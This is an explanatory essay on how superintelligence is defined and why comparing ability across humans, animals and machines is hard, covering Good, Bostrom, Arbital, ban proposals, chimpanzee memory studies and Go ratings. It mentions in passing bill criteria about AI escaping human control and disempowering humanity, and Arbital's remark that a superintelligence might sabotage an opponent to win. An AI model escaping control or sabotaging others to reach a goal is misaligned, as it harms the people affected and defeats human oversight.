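# Superintelligence defined as outperforming humans at all tasks, and the problem of comparing task difficulty across species and machines

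## What the definition says and what it leaves blank

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence that outperforms humans at all, or virtually all, cognitive tasks. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed the idea since the 1960s, often as the stage that might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Several AI companies now say they want to build a superintelligence, and some legislators want to forbid it. Both groups rely on comparing minds, which is harder than the short definitions suggest. A pocket calculator is better than any lawyer at long division but worse at everything else a lawyer does, so ranking the two requires choosing some tasks and deciding how to weigh the results. Since September 2026, the US government has used "Super Intelligence" differently, as a name for everything that federal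 law calls artificial intelligence, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### The standard wordings

The oldest of the standard definitions comes from a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

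That argument uses only one item on the list of intellectual activities. A machine that far surpassed every engineer at designing machines but was hopeless at diplomacy would start the same chain of events, provided that machine design does not depend on the skills it lacks. Good could therefore have reached his conclusion without the word "all" in his definition. He also knew that abilities can be uneven. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces a line in which he gives machines the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination.

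The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the word "superintelligence" into general use and has defined it more than once. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they do things no individual can, because they are not intellects and perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

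Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the definition that most later writers repeat. Sotos (2021) quotes it in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*: a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. On the website Edge, Bostrom instead described superintelligence as outperforming the best human brains in "every significant cognitive" domain. The standard could be much easier to meet if the comparison is with "humans" rather than "the best human brains".

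Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others last edited in June 2016, grades a machine one domain at a time. A subhuman machine performs worse than most people, and a par-human machine performs about as well as most people, better in some respects and worse in others. A weakly superhuman machine beats every human most of the time, and most humans every time. A strongly superhuman machine beats everyone by a significant margin, and an optimal one performs as well as possible. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

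The entry also contains a condition that needs no list of domains. A superintelligence pursuing a goal should not follow a plan if a human can think of another with a higher expected degree of success. The same condition applies to estimates. A superintelligence may not know the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no person should be able to say in advance that it will guess 10% too low. A single mistake that a person can spot therefore counts against the claim that a system is superintelligent. The condition is much less useful for confirming that claim, because when a plan is too complicated for anyone to check, nobody having found a better one is weak evidence.

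### When someone has to draw the line

Good and Bostrom could leave the boundary vague because their arguments did not depend on exactly when a machine crossed it, but a ban does. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its backers include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

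The petition's call for a prohibition doesn't define superintelligence. A note of context above it describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the page gives no test for when a system fits that description. This is forgivable in a petition, since the organisers wanted a short text that would show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. But the signatories want to prohibit *development*, so a regulator would have to judge whether an unfinished system would eventually fit the description.

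Bills have tended to use looser wording. A 2025 Senate bill on AI risk evaluation, as paraphrased in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, covers AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "most domains", and adds conditions about long autonomous operation and escape from human control. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported the test as exceeding human cognitive ability, leaving out "match". The difference matters because the bill carries prison terms of up to 20 years.

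Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection arises because the sponsors' wording covers a system that equals people over a broad range of tasks but fails badly at others. Such a system falls well short of Bostrom's definition. The sponsors' second criterion covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It doesn't compare a system's performance with that of humans, and it may be closer to what worries the sponsors.

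### "All", "virtually all" and "of interest"

"All" is the strictest of the quantifiers and the easiest to refute, since one counterexample is enough. Arbital gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where two players who make no mistakes always draw, and a patient child can learn to make none. No machine can far surpass that child in games between them, so Good's wording, taken literally, describes something that cannot exist. Arbital fixes this by accepting optimal play as good enough. A more general fix is dominance, which means doing at least as well as humans on every task in a set and better on at least one. Unlike Arbital's fix, which permits a tie only where nobody could do better, dominance permits ties on any task, even one that both sides do badly.

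Even "optimal" depends on what the players are trying to do. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe guarantees at least a draw, but it does not determine how often a player beats people who make mistakes. Opening in a corner leaves the opponent one safe reply out of eight, the centre, while opening in the centre leaves four, the corners. Both openings are perfect, but the corner opening will win more games against someone who replies at random, so one perfect player can be better than another at beating beginners. Arbital adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game might sabotage its opponent, which is superhuman play at something other than tic-tac-toe.

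"Virtually all" avoids the tic-tac-toe problem but introduces a counting problem. Sotos illustrates the definition with a chart of 20 domains, in which a hypothetical superintelligence beats humans in 17, or 85%. (A second chart shows a "savant", Sotos's term for a system that excels in only one or a few domains; it beats humans in two.) If we divide one of the three domains the superintelligence loses into ten narrower ones, the same machine leads in 17 of 29 domains, or 59%. If we instead divide one of the domains it wins, it leads in 26 of 29, or 90%. "Virtually all" therefore has no fixed meaning without an agreed way to divide mental work into domains.

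Sotos argues that extremely capable biotechnology software must arrive before superintelligence does, because a superintelligence must by definition excel in "all domains of interest". The quotation omits the qualifier "virtually". With that word restored, the inference fails, because biotechnology could be one of the three gaps.

The definition seems to need a phrase like "of interest", because nobody would deny that a machine was superintelligent just because it was slow at counting the vowels in a telephone directory. But the phrase also lets anyone applying the definition avoid an awkward result by declaring the task uninteresting. "Cognitive" also leaves some cases unclear. It rules out weightlifting but doesn't settle whether surgery counts.

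### The four blanks

Before any definition of this form can be applied to an actual machine, someone must specify four things: which tasks, which humans, what counts as better, and the conditions of time, tools and practice. The standard wordings specify the first three loosely and leave out the last.

| Wording | Tasks | Humans | Better | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, in History of Information | all intellectual activities | any man, however clever | far surpass | none given |
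| Bostrom, 1998 | practically every field | the best human brains | much smarter | none given |
| Bostrom's 2014 book, in Sotos | virtually all domains of interest | humans | greatly exceeds | none given |
| Arbital | all cognitive domains | all humans | significant margin, or optimal | none given |
| Future of Life Institute | essentially all cognitive tasks | all humans | significantly outperform | none given |
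| Sanders and Casar | a broad range of domains or tasks | human performance | match or exceed | none given |

The word "tasks" is unclear even once we settle how many of them a system must do. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) count eight notions of "generality" in machine learning. One is the ability to do many tasks fixed in advance, and another is the capacity to learn any task through training. A test that favours a system with one kind of generality may fail a system with the other. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticise OpenAI's 2018 standard of outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", because it reduces a choice about what society values to a matter of economics. They are writing about AGI, but anyone who lists the tasks for superintelligence has to make the same choice.

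Human ability varies widely, so "outperforming humans" could mean several things. If ten tasks each have a different world champion, a machine could beat the median person at all ten and lose to every champion. It could also have a higher *average* over the ten tasks than any individual, champions included, and still lose to the champion at each one. Good's phrase "any man however clever", applied to each activity separately, requires the machine to beat all ten champions, a standard no human has ever met. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets an even higher standard by comparing the machine with large groups of human experts.

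Whether a machine is "better" than a human depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a doctor answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and declines the other ten, while a machine gets 94 right and six wrong. The machine wins 94 to 90 if only correct answers count, but loses 90 to 76 if each wrong answer deducts three points. Whether it is "greatly" or "significantly" better also depends on the unit. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point, but it cuts errors by a factor of ten.

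The definition also doesn't specify the conditions under which humans and machines are compared. Someone asked to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head will almost certainly fail. With paper and ten minutes they will probably succeed, and with a calculator they will do as well as the calculator. Any claim that a machine outperforms people at arithmetic is therefore a claim about people without certain tools. The result also depends on practice and on how much time each side gets. Comparison is still possible, but anyone reporting the result has to report the conditions too.

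### Task, difficulty and two kinds of complexity

Anyone who could show that a machine outperforms humans at every task on a complete list would not need to say how hard the tasks are. If a definition allows exceptions, however, someone has to judge whether they matter. One obvious approach is to weight tasks by difficulty, but "difficulty" covers several quantities that often conflict.

A *task* is a situation with a goal and a rule for scoring how well a solver meets it. Beating a particular opponent at chess with five minutes on each clock is a task in this sense, but chess in general is not. *Difficulty* is how hard a task is for a given kind of solver, and an experimenter can gauge it by how often such solvers fail, how long they take or how much training they need. It is disputed whether difficulty can be defined without specifying the kind of solver.

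*Computational complexity* is a more exact measure but covers less. It describes how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit multiplications, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. The measure applies to whole families of problems, such as chess on a board of n by n squares, where the time needed to work out which side wins grows exponentially as n increases. It is almost no help with the ordinary eight-by-eight board, because a finite table could in principle list the best move in every position, although the table would have more than 10⁴⁰ entries and nobody could build it.

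The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops on a chosen reference machine. It ignores running time. Most objects have no short program, because there are too few short programs to go around. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. A million random decimal digits carry about 3.3 million bits, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that will reproduce them.

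The first million digits of pi look just as random, but a program of a few hundred characters can print them all, so their Kolmogorov complexity is roughly a thousand times smaller than that of the random digits. Their computational complexity is also low, and an ordinary laptop can compute them in about a second. Yet for a person, they are about as hard to recite from memory as the random string. Memory champions have managed tens of thousands of digits, and reciting a million at one digit per second would take eleven and a half days without sleep. The short program helps a person little, because they would have to carry it out by hand. William Shanks published 707 decimal places in 1873 after years of calculating by hand, and went wrong at the 528th.

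Perfect chess takes only a short program but an enormous amount of computation, so the two kinds of complexity can differ greatly. The rules fit on a page, and so does the instruction to examine every line of play to the end and choose the best. A program that did this would play perfectly, but it would not finish its first move in the lifetime of the universe. People play chess well, though not perfectly, after a few years of practice.

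Recognising faces is easy for people and hard to program, the reverse of reciting pi. People recognise a friend at a glance, even in bad light or with a new haircut. Programmers spent decades trying to write rules for this, with poor results, and the systems that finally worked well had learned millions of numerical settings from photographs. Running such a system on a new picture takes a modest, fixed amount of arithmetic, so the main obstacle was finding the program, and neither a program's length nor its running time measures how hard it is to find. People get their ability from evolution and from years of looking at faces, which is presumably why the task feels effortless. But they do markedly worse when the same photographs are upside down and they can't turn the page, although a program needs only one short extra instruction to rotate the picture back.

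## Ranking apes, birds and humans on the same tests

Chimpanzees may not share people's difficulty in recognizing upside-down faces. Ai, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, learned to name individuals from their faces by pressing letters on a keyboard. Tetsuro Matsuzawa, who has worked with Ai since 1977, reports in *Primate Memory* that turning the faces upside down hindered her little or not at all. He suggests that the skill is useful to animals that often hang upside down in trees, though researchers still disagree about how other primates see inverted faces.

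A scale of difficulty based on human mistakes could be wrong even for a species that shared an ancestor with us five to seven million years ago. Giving both species the same test seems to avoid this problem, because the experimenter only counts correct answers and doesn't have to say in advance how hard the test is. In the best-known result from this approach, a chimpanzee beat a group of university students at a memory game.

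### Ayumu against the students

The chimpanzee was Ai's son Ayumu, born in 2000. By age four he could touch Arabic numerals in ascending order when they were scattered over a screen. He was also very good at the masking task, a harder version in which white rectangles cover the remaining numerals as soon as the player touches the lowest one. Players could study the screen for as long as they liked before the first touch, so Sana Inoue, then a postdoctoral student in the group, designed a version with a time limit.

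Inoue and Matsuzawa published the results in 2007. Each trial began with five different numerals, say 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, at random positions on a touchscreen. After 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, white squares replaced all five. The player then had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals they covered, and one wrong touch ended the trial. Roberts and Quillinan point out in *The Chimp Challenge* that a person needs about 210 milliseconds to move their eyes from the centre of the screen to the edge. The shortest display therefore left a player no time to look at the numerals one by one.

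With 650 milliseconds, the students and Ayumu both got about 80% of the trials right, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*. With 210 milliseconds, the students dropped to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed near 80%.

There are 120 orders in which to touch five squares, so pure guessing succeeds less than 1% of the time. But a player who remembers where the lowest three numerals were and guesses the last two will be right half the time, and one who remembers only the lowest two will be right one time in six. The students' 40% is roughly what we would expect from people who usually remember two or three positions. To reach 80%, Ayumu must have known the whole order on more than half of the trials.

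The chimpanzee Ayumu had practised the task that led many people to conclude that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than humans. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, pointed out that he had many sessions on it before the researchers measured his final performance, while the nine human participants had none. Roberts and Quillinan put the difference at 500 trials for Ayumu and 50 for the humans. After practising, two people tested by Silberberg and Kearns matched Ayumu's accuracy.

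In 2010, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two university students, who reached 90% against Ayumu's 80%, according to *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022). The blogger Jason Collins had written a post titled "Chimps 1, Humans 0" in 2012 after watching videos of Ayumu. He corrected it in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (2024) because of these experiments.

Two people is a tiny sample in each case, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that adult humans cannot do what Ayumu did. A claim about chimpanzees in general needs evidence from more chimpanzees than Ayumu. Matsuzawa writes that the two other youngsters in the group also did much better than the students, but Ai did no better than the students, and Discover reported that she did worse. Inoue and Matsuzawa noted that many human children have something like photographic memory and lose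 it as they grow up. A child might therefore have been a fairer comparison for a young chimpanzee than an adult.

### What is still in dispute

Roberts and Quillinan cite Matsuzawa's *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009) for a more impressive result than the five-numeral one, 80% correct with eight numerals shown for 210 milliseconds. To see whether any human could do this, they turned the task into an online game, and about 170 people played some 16,500 trials in a month.

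At five numerals, 66 players came within 5% of Ayumu's score. This somewhat overstates the players' ability, because Roberts and Quillinan looked at players who already got more than 75% right. The game also always used consecutive numerals starting from 1, so a player who had seen 1, 2, 3 and 5 could work out that the remaining square hid the 4. With nine numerals at the shortest display time, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player's success rate was 18%.

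Ayumu appears to be ahead on the longer lists. But the typical online player stopped after 24 trials, and practice clearly mattered. In Roberts and Quillinan's analysis, each additional thousand trials was associated with about 11 percentage points more numerals touched correctly, though some of that is probably because people who are good at a game keep playing it. A fair comparison at eight numerals would be with someone who had practiced daily for years, and we can't tell from a month of casual play how that person would do.

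Matsuzawa still maintains that no human has matched Ayumu on the masking task with nine numerals, where players choose when to start. People can usually do the task if they spend ten to twenty seconds memorising the screen. Ayumu is both fast and accurate, so the ranking depends on whether the score includes time.

Later comparisons have not settled the matter. Charanek (2021) gave people masking tasks while they held an eight-digit sequence in verbal memory, and found that chimpanzees clearly outperform humans with numerals. However, the chimpanzee scores came from earlier research, so unequal practice may still explain the difference.

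In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) tested chimpanzees and humans on the same machine in the same place. They had spent three years and eight months teaching six chimpanzees the order of the numerals from 1 to 19. The six human participants took only the version in which the numerals stay visible, so their results do not help settle the memory dispute. When four numerals appeared, the people were 94% to 100% accurate. The four best chimpanzees made no mistakes with single digits and did worse when two-digit numerals were included, although one of them, Pal, was perfect again when all four numerals had two digits.

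The chimpanzees were faster, making their first touch after about 700 milliseconds on average, compared with about 1,000 for the people. One person got everything right by waiting around five or six seconds each time, but the average excludes those times. Nobody had told the people to hurry, and they weren't working for pieces of raisin and apple, as the chimpanzees were. The ranking depends on whether the scoring rewards speed, which would favour the chimpanzees, or accuracy, which would favour the people.

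Researchers also disagree about what the flashed-numeral test measures. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it, and Read and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in it, compared with about seven for adult humans. A player who remembered two items and guessed the rest would score 17% on the 2007 test, so Ayumu's 80% seems to contradict their estimate. Read and colleagues reply that Ayumu wasn't using working memory. They suggest that he used something like a brief photographic image, and that the white squares may not have erased the after-image the numerals left on his retina.

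Matsuzawa tells a story that counts against the after-image explanation. A noise outside distracted Ayumu in the middle of a trial, and about ten seconds later he turned back to the screen and touched all five squares in the right order. A retinal after-image would presumably be useless by then, but this is a single anecdote. Read and colleagues also rely on the claim that Ayumu lost his ability when the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, which would be strange if he were relying on memory. That claim contradicts the other accounts, in which he scored about 80% at every display time.

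A different memory test has led to a similar dispute. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees working memory is remarkably similar to our own* reports that chimpanzees performed like seven-year-old children. In this test, each of up to six boxes contains food, and the chimpanzee opens them one at a time, trying not to reopen one it has already emptied. In one version, the boxes all look different and the experimenter shuffles them after every choice, so remembering their positions doesn't help. Only one of nine chimpanzees, Kofi, reached six boxes in that version. He opened an average of 5.67 boxes before making a mistake, compared with 4.0 for seven-year-olds.

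Read and colleagues object that this compares the best chimpanzee with the average child. They extrapolate the other eight chimpanzees' scores to six boxes, get an average of 3.36, and put chimpanzees level with children of three and a half. The objection seems arithmetically right to me, but their figure depends on extending a straight line to a level that those eight animals never reached.

### Contextual variables and Macphail's null hypothesis

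Ayumu had more practice than the students partly because the numeral task is harder to explain to a chimpanzee. An experimenter can explain it to a student in one sentence, but a chimpanzee has to work out the rule from hundreds of rewarded trials. Designers of tests for both animals and machines also favour rewards over instructions, as in The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games*. By the time the animal understands the task, it has had a great deal of practice. Experimenters can give two species the same amount of practice or the same amount of explanation, but it is hard to do both.

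Practice is one example of a contextual variable, a feature of a test that changes scores without reflecting the ability under study. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) credits M. E. Bitterman with introducing the idea in 1965. Fish had failed to improve at reversal learning, in which the experimenter repeatedly switches which of two options earns the reward. Bitterman pointed out that the fish might lack some mental capacity, or they might have been less hungry than the other animals, less interested in the reward, or less able to see the options or make the required movement.

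Even careful experiments can contain such differences. In the floating peanut test, a peanut lies in a narrow tube and can only be reached by adding water until it floats to the top. Read and colleagues report that when the tube already held some water, 5 of 21 chimpanzees succeeded, as did 17% of four-year-old children and 75% of eight-year-olds. They conclude that chimpanzees perform like children between four and five. But the children had a pitcher of water, whereas the chimpanzees had to fetch water in their mouths and spit it into the tube, a method that might never have occurred to some of the eight-year-olds.

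The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in a 1982 book and in papers of 1985 and 1987 that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. He thought the data hadn't ruled out the null hypothesis that fish, pigeons, rats and monkeys are equally intelligent, because contextual variables could explain every difference in their scores. He made an exception for humans, whom he credited with a special capacity for language.

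In his hypothesis, Macphail denied two kinds of difference between species. A *qualitative* difference would mean that one species has a mental mechanism that another lacks. A *quantitative* difference would mean that both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently, for instance by learning faster or reaching a higher final score. Most of his colleagues disliked the idea, and two of them called it "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition".

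Pigeons provide some of the best evidence for his side. In a matching task, the animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and then has to choose the circle over a vertical line. It might grasp the general idea of "same", or just memorise which side to choose for each arrangement of shapes. To find out which, the experimenter introduces new stimuli, such as red and green. An animal with the general idea should do almost as well as before. Infant chimpanzees did, scoring about 85% on their first trials with new stimuli. Early studies of pigeons mostly found failure, or success that had a simpler explanation.

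Researchers then changed two details of the procedure. They had the pigeons peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, which seems to have made the birds treat the sample as a separate thing to be matched. They also trained the birds with three stimuli instead of two. Two stimuli produce only four arrangements of sample and choices, which a pigeon can memorise, but three produce twelve. Colombo and Scarf report that with both changes, pigeons transferred to new stimuli as well as monkeys did, and failed where monkeys failed.

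The same thing happened with lists. Monkeys and pigeons can both learn to peck or touch five items in a fixed order, A to E. When experimenters then showed them just two items at a time, monkeys got every pair in the right order, while pigeons were at chance on pairs from the middle of the list, such as B and C. This suggested that monkeys had a mental list and pigeons had only a few rules about the two ends. But the sudden switch to a test with only pairs may have confused the pigeons. When Scarf and Colombo trained pigeons on a four-item list and mixed a few B–C pairs into the familiar trials, all four birds did very well.

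In both cases, an apparent lack of ability disappeared once someone found the right conditions. Success is therefore much easier to interpret than failure. Passing a well-designed matching test shows that a pigeon can match, but a pigeon may fail only because it needed to peck more.

### The case against Macphail

The null hypothesis may be impossible to refute. However many contextual variables an experimenter rules out, a defender can suggest another, and Macphail admitted that no finite list of them exists. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, is sympathetic to the hypothesis but concedes that nobody may ever be able to show it is false. Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that there isn't one, since a test with few animals or a crude scoring rule will miss real differences.

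Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, think that some experiments avoid this problem by including an easier version of the same task. In the easy version of one hidden-object task, the animal watches food move behind one of several screens and has to find it. In the hard version, the food is inside a container, which the experimenter moves behind the screens and then shows to be empty, so the animal has to infer where the food was left. Great apes, parrots and members of the crow family pass the hard version, while lemurs and several other mammals pass only the easy one.

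A lemur that passes the easy version is evidently hungry enough, sees well enough and can reach the food, so hunger, eyesight and reach can't explain its failure on the hard version. A defender of Macphail could still say that the hard version takes longer or demands more attention. But attention is at least partly a mental capacity, so a defender who appeals to it starts to concede the difference in mental ability that they meant to deny.

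Bastos and Taylor also use a comparison of crows and their relatives, in which food-storing species do better than non-storing species on a task involving locations but about equally well on a task involving colours. If the non-storing species were poorly motivated, they would presumably have scored lower on both tasks. Cross and colleagues, in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, mention a similar case, in which non-human primates learn some visual categories faster when a single feature decides the answer, but pigeons do not. A pattern of strengths and weaknesses within each species is harder to explain away than a single low score.

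Their third argument is about evolutionary distance. A fair test should be hardest to design for distantly related animals, because their senses and habits differ most. If unfair tests caused all the differences in scores, distant relatives should therefore get the most different scores. But apes and parrots, whose last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, pass several of the same tests that many mammals fail. This is good evidence against the strongest form of Macphail's claim, though it is weaker if researchers have worked harder to design suitable tests for parrots than for, say, goats.

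*The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) summarised a collection of papers on Macphail's work. Nearly all of them agreed with him that there are no qualitative differences, but most disagreed with him about quantitative ones. The three editors had also contributed to the collection and broadly sided with Macphail. Bastos and Taylor, who also contributed, think it is too early to judge the qualitative half of his hypothesis, because researchers have spent more effort looking for abilities unique to humans than for differences between other species.

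Pigeons needed 20 pecks and three stimuli before they showed that they could match, while monkeys needed one response and two stimuli. Colombo and Scarf suggest that the more intelligent species may be the one that needs fewer such adjustments, because its behaviour is more flexible. The number of adjustments, which otherwise complicates comparisons between species, would then be a measure of intelligence.

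However, the number of adjustments depends on where the experimenter starts. If the standard matching test had begun as a test for pigeons, with 20 responses and three stimuli, nobody would have counted those features as concessions to pigeons. A fair count would need a neutral starting point, or tests that began with many different species. Colombo and Scarf have a better argument, which is about transfer. They expect monkeys to be able to apply what they have learned to a wider range of new situations than pigeons can, and humans to a wider range still.

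### Thirty-six species and a transparent cylinder

If contextual variables can distort a comparison between two species, they should be a serious problem for a comparison of 36. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks they considered measures of self-control. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015) describes both tasks.

In the cylinder task, the animal first learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then replaces it with a transparent one. The animal can now see the food, but has to go round to one of the ends as before instead of reaching straight for it. Bumping into the wall counts as an error. In the A-not-B task, the animal learns that food is always in one place, then watches the experimenter move it to another. Searching in the old place counts as an error.

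Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Social group size, which some theories treat as the main reason intelligence evolved, was not a strong predictor. Great apes scored highest on the cylinder task. One anatomical measurement seemed enough to rank a wide range of animals.

But the 36 species included very few birds. Kabadayi, Taylor, von Bayern and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to three species in the crow family, which did as well as great apes. A raven's brain weighs roughly 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that brain size did predict the scores among birds. So a bigger brain may go with better performance within a group of related animals, but the relationship doesn't hold between ravens and chimpanzees. Birds also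 pack their neurons more tightly than primates do, so brain size may be the wrong thing to compare.

More exceptions followed. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* added a small songbird to the list of high performers. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* added cats, and also found that the size of the apparatus mattered, which is just the kind of contextual variable Bitterman had in mind. Parrots were a puzzle in the other direction. They are among the best animals at turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, so a poor score with the cylinder raises the question in the title of *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?*

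A bird that has no experience of following human hands may fail the A-not-B task however much self-control it has, because it doesn't notice where the food went and searches in the old place. Bastos and Taylor describe an experiment in which New Caledonian crows did badly at first, but performed about as well as great apes after training in which they watched an experimenter's hands move food between cups.

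This result should make us cautious about a 2025 reanalysis of the MacLean data. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* concludes that only monkeys and apes have this kind of self-control, because only they beat chance in the A-not-B task, where a random choice among three cups succeeds a third of the time. It also notes that A-not-B scores were linked to brain size only in monkeys and apes, which is further evidence against using brain size as a general yardstick. The conclusion about self-control is much less secure, because the bird sample seems to have contained only three species, and the crows' improvement after training shows that an animal can score low by not following the hands.

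Kabadayi and colleagues call the ability to hold back a useless movement, which the cylinder task tests, *motor self-regulation*. They reserve "self-control" for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later, which is more demanding. Beran similarly argues that we can learn little from the 36-species study about how self-control evolved. If a raven and a chimpanzee both walk round a transparent cylinder, this shows that both can hold back a reach, but they may still differ greatly in how long they would wait for a better meal.

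### Does one score predict the next?

Researchers use tests such as the cylinder and flashed-numeral tasks because they hope that a good score on one task indicates ability on others. In humans it often does, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds. Psychologists call what these scores have in common a *general factor*. Read and colleagues cite research in which children's working memory at age five predicted their school results six years later better than IQ did.

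Bastos and Taylor review less encouraging evidence from animals. Dogs that did well on one test of inhibition did not reliably do well on others meant to measure the same thing. Another team gave 200 pheasant chicks three foraging problems and found no consistent individual differences across them. The researchers suspected that the scores depended more on motivation than on cognitive ability.

These results don't prove that animals have no general factor, because unreliable tests could hide one. If an animal's score on a test changes from day to day, it can't correlate well with scores on other tests. Scores on a well-practised task can be very stable, though. When Muramatsu and Matsuzawa gave their six chimpanzees the same numeral tests twice, six months apart, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94. The chimpanzees' scores also ranged from 85% for Ayumu to 57% for a female called Pan.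 But every test involved touching numerals in order, so the stable differences could be differences in that one skill.

Even a strong general factor within one species would not justify conclusions about another. If a student with no practice had got 80% right at 210 milliseconds, we might reasonably expect that student to be good at remembering telephone numbers too, because we know something from human studies about how memory skills go together. We can't infer the same about Ayumu, who got the same score, because chimpanzees may combine these skills quite differently. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* reports that the young chimpanzees' success with numerals went along with weaker performance in several other areas, including imitation and matching information across the senses.

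A single win supports only limited conclusions. Ayumu's score shows that at least one chimpanzee can remember the order of five numerals after seeing them for a fifth of a second, and that he did this better than the nine people he was compared with, who had little practice. It doesn't show that chimpanzees have better memories than humans, and it wouldn't have shown that even if Silberberg and Kearns had never trained anyone on the task.

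Using many tests at once is an obvious improvement. Read and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 German toddlers, aged about two and a half, and 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries. The toddlers did better than the chimpanzees on the social tests, but not on the tests about the physical world.

If the two groups were level on the physical tests, the toddlers come close to dominance on those two averages, with one win and one tie, so no choice of weights could put the chimpanzees ahead. But this holds only for the tests in the set. Matsuzawa followed wild chimpanzees at Bossou, in Guinea, where the forest has about 600 plant species and the chimpanzees use around a third of them. They know when each fruit is available and where to find it. A two-year-old would do very badly at finding food there, so adding that one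 task to the set would end the toddlers' dominance.

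## What it means to be better than humans at one game: Go

Limiting the comparison to one task should end disputes about which tasks to include, but it can still be unclear which player is better. The board game Go seems ideal for testing this. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board than the other, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The rules are exact, almost every game has a winner, and computers have beaten the best professionals for a decade. Yet one program usually beats a top Go program but loses to ordinary amateurs.

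### How Go programs got their ratings

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and a later version beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. Its successors learned by playing against themselves, without human games. David Wu released one of the strongest, KataGo, in 2019, and it is free to download. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search uses the network to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

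Researchers usually compare Go programs with people using Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only differences between ratings matter. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. With a typical setting, a player who should win 76% of the time gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a loss.

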